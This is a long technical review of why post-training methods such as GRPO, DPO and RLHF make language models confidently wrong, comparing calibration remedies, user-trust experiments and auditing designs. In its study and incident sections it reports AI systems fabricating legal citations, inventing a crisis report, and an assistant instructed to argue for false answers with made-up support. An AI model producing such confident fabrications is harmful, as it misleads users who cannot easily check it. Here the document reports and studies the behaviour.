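Ma and colleagues go further and state that, unless developers add a term that rewards variety, every optimum of this objective puts all the probability on a single right response. This is false as worded. If a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "Lyon", any split of probability between the first two earns the full reward, as long as "Lyon" gets none. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that every distribution over right responses is equally good. In their proof, they then select the optima in which one response has all the probability, but the objective does not favour these over the others.

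So if training does collapse onto one response, the cause must lie in the route it takes. A simple version of the training shows how this can happen. When a model chooses from a fixed list of responses, the standard update changes each response's logit in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

"Paris" and "It's Paris" earn the same reward, but training pushes the likelier answer up more. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.40 for "Paris", 0.20 for "It's Paris" and 0.40 for "Lyon", then by the time accuracy reaches 99%, "Paris" has 0.88 and "It's Paris" has 0.11. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to 8:1. With endless training, the probability of "Paris" would approach 1. Ma and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in this simplified case, though not for the reason they give.

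Many training recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With that penalty, the optimal model multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor, so a right response that started out twice as likely as another would stay twice as likely. Ma and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

None of this is overconfidence yet. The model in the example has fewer ways of saying Paris, which is the correct answer. Its confidence jumps from 0.40 to 0.88 when measured by whole-sequence probability, but grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.99, which matches the accuracy.

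Certainty in a wrong answer is harder to explain. Ma and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to each question (eight in their runs) and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model doesn't change. A question about a birthplace the model never learned will usually produce such a group, so training on it neither discourages nor reinforces the wrong answers.

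The certainty must therefore spread from other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a model's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training problem will also be nearly certain on similar problems, where its answer may be wrong. This is plausible for a maths problem with one number changed. It's much less clear that a question about a minor footballer's birthplace is similar to anything in a maths training set. Ma and colleagues didn't measure how far the effect extends.

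Their results are also less one-sided than their theory. Over five maths tests, accuracy-only training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 49.0% to 60.4%. The ECE of its token-based confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy moved closer to confidence, while AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749. The overconfidence measure rose in the same comparison, but it is hard to interpret. Its formula adds up only some of the terms in the ECE, so it can't be larger than the ECE, yet the paper lists it at 0.362.

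### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument about benchmarks as well as training. Most leading benchmarks use this grading, so developers who compete on them end up favouring models that guess.

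"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and 0 from declining.

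This incentive explains guessing better than it explains confidence. Ordinary grading gives a guess the same score whether the model adds "30% sure" or "99% sure". The reward has to depend on the stated confidence to affect it.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues introduced such a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also from 2025. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence *c* after its answer. The reward is

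*z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the usual accuracy reward minus the squared error from the Brier score. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out at *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². The best confidence to state is therefore *p*, which leaves a reward of *p*², and this is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

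The accuracy term is essential. Suppose a model can give either an answer with a 60% chance of being right or one with a 10% chance, and it states its confidence honestly. Under RLCR, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.01 for the second. With only the squared-error penalty, the expected rewards would be −0.24 and −0.09, so the model would score higher by giving the worse answer and reporting low confidence in it.

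Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with accuracy-only training on the five maths tests, using stated confidence for both. RLCR cut ECE from 0.372 to 0.139 and raised AUROC from 0.532, barely above chance, to 0.753. Accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with accuracy-only training, although the accuracy-only model reached 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. They conclude that improving calibration reduces accuracy.

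Other papers haven't found that drop in accuracy on maths. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLCR was 1.2 points more accurate than accuracy-only training. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was less accurate by under one point.

The theory behind the claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration is also incomplete. Ma and colleagues reason that right answers tend to carry higher confidence, so an update that makes right answers likelier also raises confidence, when an overconfident model should be lowering it. But their proof leaves out that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Under their simplifying assumptions, such an update raises accuracy in proportion to the variance of correctness, and raises average confidence in proportion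 to the covariance between confidence and correctness. When confidence lies between 0 and 1, this covariance can't exceed the variance, so average confidence rises no faster than accuracy. With a squared-error penalty, the conflict therefore disappears once the proof includes both effects.

DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) may still be a useful remedy. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for being right trains only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward trains only the confidence. The target confidence is halfway between the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of responses in the group that were right. If two of eight responses are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six.

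The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because stating the true success rate doesn't always maximize the expected reward. If two of eight responses are right and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, it does best by stating 0.125 every time, although its true success rate is 0.25. If six are right, it does best by stating 0.875 instead of 0.75. With squared differences, it would do best by stating the true rates, 0.25 and 0.75.

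DCPO still did well on the maths tests, with 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DCPO again had a lower ECE than RLCR on maths, but also slightly lower accuracy.

### Why stated confidence gets stuck

Wang and colleagues noticed that, at the start of training, rewards like these have little variation in stated confidence to act on. They drew ten responses to each training question from each of three models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers came with almost the same few high confidence values as right ones.

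They then followed an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, in which ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise as training went on. The model kept using the same few confidence values and mostly changed how often it used each. On separate test sets, the trained model ranked its answers better than the released one, but its confidence still responded too little to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

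The update rule that favours the likelier wording of "Paris" also explains this. The push on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on one kind of question, but gives a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.30 is then about 0.004. If the model gave the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. And with eight responses per question, there's only an 8% chance that any of them gives 0.30 and gets the better reward.

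CalibSFT, the researchers' solution, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence in each response with the average of the question's success rate and that response's own result, the same mixture DCPO uses. They prove that under any strictly proper score, the same confidence is optimal whether the target is this mixture or plain correctness. DCPO loses this property because it uses an absolute difference.

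Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, the training set includes equal numbers of responses at every target value. The model learns the confidence targets from all these responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to produce incorrect solutions.

All the training was on maths. The out-of-distribution tests were eight sets of general questions, including TriviaQA and PopQA:

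| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| Accuracy-only | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
| DCPO | 64.7%, 0.122, 0.782 | 44.0%, 0.324, 0.681 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5%, 0.142, 0.799 | 46.4%, 0.255, 0.612 |
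| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8%, 0.104, 0.851 | 44.8%, 0.173, 0.728 |

The accuracy-only row is some of the best evidence that overconfidence spreads beyond the subject a model is trained on. After training on maths alone, the model was worse calibrated and slightly less accurate on general questions.

RLCR and DCPO help on general questions, but their ECE there is two to three times as high as on maths. Always stating a 45% chance would give a Brier score of about 0.247 on these questions. RLCR scored 0.311 and DCPO 0.329, both worse, so a user would have done better to ignore their stated confidence. Applying CalibSFT first improved the scores to 0.232 and 0.217, slightly better than always stating 45%. These figures are averages over eight sets, and only one of them, PopQA, was built to include obscure subjects.

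### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues think a single confidence score is used for two different estimates. Before a model starts to reason, it can estimate only how often it would get the question right. Afterwards, it can judge the particular answer it has written. Their method, CALIBER, asks for a confidence score at both points. It trains the first against the success rate of the whole group of responses and the second against the result of the individual response, using squared error for both.

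They trained 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models on maths problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with RLCR and with a simplified DCPO that keeps the mixed target but uses squared error and doesn't separate the rewards. Each cell gives the ECE for the smaller model, then the larger one. The last three rows are out-of-distribution tests. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

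| Test | Accuracy-only | RLCR | Simplified DCPO | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211, 0.162 | 0.092, 0.029 | 0.059, 0.027 | 0.028, 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609, 0.400 | 0.149, 0.130 | 0.127, 0.100 | 0.093, 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317, 0.418 | 0.161, 0.144 | 0.141, 0.119 | 0.082, 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789, 0.942 | 0.546, 0.437 | 0.540, 0.374 | 0.296, 0.399 |

The maths row makes every method look slightly better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which version of each model to report. The other rows don't have this problem.

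The SimpleQA row matters most for obscure facts, and the models got only about 5% of it right. The smaller model's ECE of 0.296 is a large improvement on 0.789, but it still means that the model's average stated confidence was about 35%. Its Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.048 it would have scored by always stating 5%. On TriviaQA, where it was right 63% of the time, its Brier score of 0.173 was clearly better than the 0.233 it would have scored by always stating 63%.

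Accuracy mostly held up, except on GPQA after RLCR. There the larger model got 42.8% right, compared with 59.9% after accuracy-only training and 58.0% with CALIBER.

To test whether the choice of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. The swapped version had a higher ECE than CALIBER on all three out-of-distribution tests for both models. On SimpleQA, the smaller model's ECE was 0.529 with the swap and 0.296 without it. Some of the difference may come from the training schedules, which also differed. CALIBER began with a stage that rewarded only the first confidence, because without this stage that confidence got stuck on a few values, while the swapped version rewarded accuracy from the start.

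The second confidence estimate was close to the first. On the out-of-distribution tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after it wrote a correct answer and fell by 4 after a wrong one.

### The DPO margin

Preference optimisation needs a separate explanation, because it has no score for right answers at all. DPO works with a margin, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

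Δ = ln(new probability ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new probability ÷ old probability of the rejected answer).

If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. The loss for the pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant, often 0.1. Its slope is

−β/(1 + e^(βΔ)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is negative for every finite margin, so training keeps pushing the margin up, however large it already is. Huang and colleagues consider this the source of confident errors.

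But the pressure shrinks quickly as the margin grows. Leaving out the factor β, it is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when βΔ is 2 and 0.007 when βΔ is 5. With steady training, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The pressure never reaches zero only because DPO treats each comparison as unanimous. If the data recorded that 70% of people preferred the first answer and 30% the second, the pressure would reach zero at βΔ = 0.85, where the loss would be at its minimum.

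Huang and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their further claim that a growing margin makes the model certain about facts it never learned. The margin depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it can grow without limit while the preferred answer's probability stays at 0.02 and the rejected answer's falls towards zero. The model would then remain unsure among all the other answers.

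An even bigger limitation is that the derivation covers only the training pairs. Only one of the 22,267 test questions overlapped with the 3,000 pairs. The derivation doesn't explain why learning to prefer one essay to another should make a model more certain about a footballer. This evidently happens to some extent, since repeated training on the pairs widened the gap between the top two logits for the first token of the test answers. But the size of the training margins is a poor predictor of confident errors. On a second preference dataset, the margins peaked at 9.0 instead of 36.7, yet the model made more confident errors, 1,718 against 1,630.

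Qwen3-8B is a more direct counterexample. It began with widely spread first-token probabilities, the condition under which the theory predicts runaway margin growth, but DPO training did not produce that growth. The always-positive pressure was also present, so something else about a model or its earlier training must determine whether the margins grow this way.

Their remedy caps the margin. Once βΔ reaches a ceiling of at most 3.8, the pair stops influencing the model. The ceiling is lower where the starting model was unsure, but only slightly. At Mistral-7B's average first-token entropy it is about 3.5. By the time βΔ reaches 3.8, the pressure has already fallen to 4% of its starting strength, so the cap should matter mainly in long training, and it did:

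| Passes over the pairs | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, ordinary then capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6%, 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8%, 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8%, 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9%, 47.6% |

These results are already out-of-distribution, because the test questions are almost entirely unlike the training pairs. They show that the cap prevents the harm from excessive training but does little about the other confident errors, since the post-trained Mistral model already made 1,615 of them before this training began. Calibration also kept getting worse under the cap, as ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten. On Qwen3-8B, where there was no runaway growth to stop, the cap left the number of confident errors about the same.

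### Reward models that favour confident wording

In RLHF, a learned reward model scores the answers, and it can be biased. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng and colleagues attached statements of high or low confidence to answers and found that reward models tended to score the confident versions higher, whether or not the answers were good.

This bias toward confident wording can do harm where accuracy-only training has no effect. If every response to a question about an obscure town is wrong, an accuracy reward gives them all the same score, but a biased reward model still scores the confident-sounding one higher. A habit of confident wording can also carry over to other subjects more easily than knowledge can.

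Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model on answers with confidence statements attached, so that it rewards high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores, adding a bonus for stating high confidence when an answer scores above the running average and for stating low confidence when it scores below. Both reduced calibration error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with little change in accuracy.

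The two remedies depend on the reward model recognising the better answer. It may be able to do that when one explanation is muddled, but it can't tell a minor footballer's real birthplace from a wrong one if it never learned where the player was born. For rare facts, a reward based on an answer key is safer.

### Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

If text prediction favours calibration and reinforcement learning damages it, developers could finish training with another round of text prediction. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tried this in *Know When You're Wrong*, using Qwen3-4B, whose developers had ended its training with reinforcement learning.

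In tests on seven tasks, including trivia, grade-school maths and news classification, supervised fine-tuning lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO training on the same data made confidence less reliable. Confidence was the rescaled probability of the chosen label on the classification tasks and a yes-or-no version of P(True) on the others.

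For maths and trivia, the model trained on its own correct answers instead of those in the original datasets, which kept its style of reasoning intact. Fine-tuning on the original grade-school maths solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

They also used the model's confidence to decide when it should look something up. On TriviaQA, this achieved 95% of the possible accuracy gain with 58% of the lookups.

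But the training data covered all seven of the test tasks, as well as the question about whether an answer is correct, so the ECE of 0.034 was measured on familiar kinds of question. The CalibSFT experiment is a better guide to unfamiliar ones, because its fine-tuning used only maths. Without any later reinforcement learning, this fine-tuning nearly halved the ECE on general questions, from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model stated lower confidence on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

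## Whether users notice confident errors

None of these training methods makes a model's confidence trustworthy on the hardest questions, so some confident errors will still reach users. These errors would do less harm if users could spot them. Several experiments offer some evidence on whether they can, but none compared questions about obscure subjects with questions about famous ones.

### Judging a single answer

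Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each participant judged 40 answers and saw the model's explanations but not its confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of the participants' estimates and of the model's confidence (0.5 is chance), for people who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

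| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people did only slightly better than guessing at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and they overestimated how often the models were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at telling them apart. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the overestimate may be larger or smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

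The study also varied the length of the explanations, from a bare answer of about 9 words to a paragraph of about 115 words with GPT-3.5. People believed the answer more when the explanation was longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, let participants look things up, as real users can. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with two possible answers each, along with a model's response, its links and a search panel. Half of the responses were wrong. People who saw no information about the model's uncertainty agreed with 83% of the right responses and 52% of the wrong ones. They could partly tell right from wrong responses, but when the model was wrong, they did about as well as if they had guessed. They still rated their confidence in their own answers to those questions at 4.1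 out of 5.

### Learning from an assistant's record

People use the same assistant repeatedly, so they might learn how far to trust it even if they miss many of its errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether an Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball would be smoother than a real one. On average, participants got about half the questions right.

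Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

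The fifth conversation tests whether people had learned anything about the assistant's reliability. The assistant's task there was the same regardless of its earlier record, so if people adopted its answer more often after a good record than after a bad one, they had learned something. The last three columns give the share of people who adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
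|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (420 people) | One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (386 people) | One they were sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

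Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The table leaves out about half of them, who got a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the people in experiment 4 who took advice from another person or gave it.

When people received feedback, they relied less on an assistant that had been wrong, but they showed no sign of learning anything without it. In experiment 3, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people to abandon a correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had been right every time. Participants had been 95% sure of that answer on average.

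The 10-point gap doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive, because those two groups had only 97 people in total and the gap's 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to 30. But the interval excludes anything like the 46-point advantage that a good record gave when people received feedback.

People without feedback still resisted many of the individual errors. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations of experiment 3, they gave in to 81% of its true arguments and 48% of its false ones. But the false arguments didn't make them less likely to follow it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In experiment 2, people followed the always-wrong and always-right assistants equally in the fifth conversation, yet in a survey afterwards they rated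 the always-wrong one as having made more errors.

Trust also started high. In experiment 4, the assistant won 83% of first disagreements, before it had any record, while human advisors won 50%.

These percentages don't estimate how often people accept a model's mistakes in daily life. The assistant was trying to persuade participants, whereas a model that gets a birthplace wrong usually isn't trying to persuade anyone. Participants couldn't consult other sources, and in the first three experiments, which used psychology students, they earned nothing for correct answers. But participants had already committed to an answer of their own, and many real users haven't.

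### How much prior knowledge protects people

People who know the answer are better at resisting false arguments, but they still often give in. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record couldn't have influenced the result. True arguments were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones among people who were 50% sure of their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive among people who were 90% sure. Nearly all of that difference came from people who had been right to begin with. Their estimated chance of giving in fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence.

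People were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Those who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead than others, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

### What this suggests for rare questions

No experiment has tested this directly, so what follows is an inference. Someone who asks where a minor footballer was born usually has no answer of their own. The closest case is experiment 2, where participants were only 23% confident in their answer to the fifth question, and 89% of them followed an assistant that had been wrong every time.

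Obscure facts may be harder to check by thought alone than the reasoning questions were. A reader can catch a bad argument about billiard balls if it contradicts itself, but the name of a wrong town contains no such clue. Experiment 3 gives some support for this, because its hints named an answer without arguing for it. When people who got no feedback disagreed with a hint, they accepted 25% of the true hints and 32% of the false ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart.

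Feedback is also likely to be scarce. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical questions never get settled. A user who puts the wrong birthplace in an article may never learn of the error and so won't complain about it, which is one reason complaints give a biased sample of a model's failures.

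The feedback users do get could even make things worse, because most of it will concern familiar subjects, on which the model is usually right. In experiment 3, 67% of people gave up a correct answer on the advice of the assistant with a perfect record if they had received feedback on that record, compared with 38% if they hadn't. If trust carries over from famous subjects to obscure ones, a model with a well-earned reputation for accuracy will be especially convincing when it makes something up.

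The main reason to doubt this pessimistic conclusion is that users can easily look up a birthplace if a good source exists. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people given no uncertainty information clicked a link on 56% of questions and ran a search on 34%. It is unclear whether users would make the same effort for an obscure fact outside an experiment that gave them a search panel.

### Wording and sources

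People rely less on an answer when the model expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The published figures come in steps of 4 points, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

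*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar test in French, German and Japanese, with 45 bilingual speakers of each language, who did half of it in English. The questions were very hard geography trivia, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the opening of the model's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. This isolates the effect of wording, but it can't show whether people would have noticed a wrong answer.

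| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply error rates by reliance rates to estimate "overreliance risk", the probability that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. They did not observe this directly, and the two rates come from different questions. The error rates come from MMLU and the reliance rates from geography trivia, where GPT-4o's error rate may differ.

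The Japanese results show why adding hedges isn't enough. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues add that people rely even more on answers that express no level of confidence than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely express confidence unless asked, so people can believe a confident error even when its wording doesn't convey confidence.

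Hedges help most when they appear on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues wrote low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of each explanation, then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In this simulation, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because knowing that the model was probably wrong didn't tell them which answer was right.

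For rare questions, matching the wording to the model's confidence could backfire. If post-training has inflated that confidence, the model will write "I am sure" next to many of its errors. The wording would have to reflect a recalibrated score or a probe's output instead.

More detailed displays of uncertainty haven't done better so far. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, and coloured highlights on uncertain words. None made people's answers more accurate. The highlights made people agree with the model more often, and the scores for each step made them click fewer links. Overconfident scores may partly explain these results, since current methods produce them and the researchers deliberately kept them.

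Sources seem to help users notice wrong answers more than explanations do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who saw passages from a search tool did about as well as those who had the full text, and worked faster. Those who saw a model's explanation were also quick, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

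Users' habits matter too. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible false statements into a model's replies. People who accepted few of them tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking a reply, while those who accepted many kept going back to the model's replies. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, adds that these users sometimes hesitated over a false statement before accepting it.

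### Whether people can learn caution from an AI

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that when people worked with an AI, their self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they stopped working with it. This made most people's calibration worse.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found that the effect can also be useful. 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures with feedback, then 100 more with an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally 180 with neither. Their bonus depended on their Brier score in the last part.

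Everyone saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time, but three groups saw them in different forms. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100%. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average reliability error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. The novices started out far too confident, and the cautious display seems to have taught them to give less extreme probabilities in general. They didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt, since their resolution didn't improve clearly more than the other groups'.

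The study doesn't show that an overconfident language model would have the same benefit. Its classifier was underconfident, and it sorted pictures instead of answering questions. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer during the final test, so the study didn't measure whether they would have caught its errors. The test came in the same session as the training, so the improvement may not last.

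## Auditing for confident errors without relying on complaints

Users can't report errors they haven't noticed, so a developer who relies on complaints will miss most confident errors. Feedback is scarce even when giving it takes one click. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found that they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6% of 36,000 turns. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research that describes such feedback as noisy and skewed towards crude approval or rejection.

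Complaints can also mislead a developer about where the errors are. Suppose a model gives 100,000 confident answers. Of these, 1,000 are about rare subjects, and 250 of those are wrong. The other 99,000 are about familiar subjects, and 990 of those are wrong. If users report one in ten errors on familiar subjects but only one in a hundred on rare ones, the developer gets 99 complaints about familiar subjects and two or three about rare ones. Rare subjects account for about 20% of the errors but under 3% of the complaints. Complaints may even fall because the wrong answers have become more convincing.

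Complaints are still useful for testing whether a new model repeats known mistakes. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. Its system card warns that error rates in this test should be much higher than in everyday use. The test also can't include any mistake that nobody flagged.

Another common safeguard is to have people review the answers with the lowest confidence, but confident errors never reach those reviewers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) connects this to verification bias, a problem long known in medical testing. If confidence determines which answers people check, the checked answers don't represent the rest. Suppose reviewers check the least confident 20% of answers and find half of them right. The other 80% could be all wrong or all right, so overall accuracy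 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Sometimes there are hardly any low-confidence answers to review. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. They also trained a classifier to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using 15 features visible to users, such as length, hedging and readability. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so reviewers couldn't have spotted the suspicious answers by their appearance either.

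### Evidence from public incidents

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 failures of AI systems from court records, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and classed 19 (53%) as silent. In one, a New York attorney's 2023 court brief cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The citations looked valid, and the attorney's own review didn't catch them.

Bajaj calls an incident silent if no monitoring alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint, so the 53% includes some incidents that users reported. It also isn't a share of all failures, because the collection leaves out those that nobody noticed and most of those that did too little harm to reach a court or a newspaper. The collection also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which isn't a language model.

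Bajaj assigned the silent labels alone. A second engineer sorted 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but didn't check whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation systems, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

The breakdown by type is more useful than the total. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were, and that group includes the made-up citations. This makes sense because ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a system responds and how quickly, not whether its answer is true.

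*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant system, all selected because they were silent. People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. In one case, error messages leaked into the assistant's source material, and the assistant turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the incidents were software faults, not gaps in a model's knowledge, but they are a good reason to read some of the output on a schedule.

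### Designing the audit

An audit for confident errors starts with all the answers a model gave users over a period such as a month, along with the model's confidence in each. The auditor groups the answers by how rare the question is and how high the stakes are, then has people check a random sample from each group.

The auditor can use the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject to estimate its rarity. A few broad tiers are enough, since page views don't rank obscure subjects reliably. The tiers should include moderately obscure subjects, where Huang and colleagues found many of the confident errors. Subjects without a Wikipedia page and events after the training cutoff each need a separate stratum.

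Stakes are the harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong birthplace usually does little harm, while a wrong dose of a rarely prescribed drug could kill someone. Both kinds of question are rare, but an auditor who puts them in one stratum may draw 200 questions about birthplaces and none about doses.

Within each stratum, most of the sample should come from answers with confidence of at least 0.95. The auditor also needs some less confident answers, because reliability error and resolution depend on accuracy at every confidence level.

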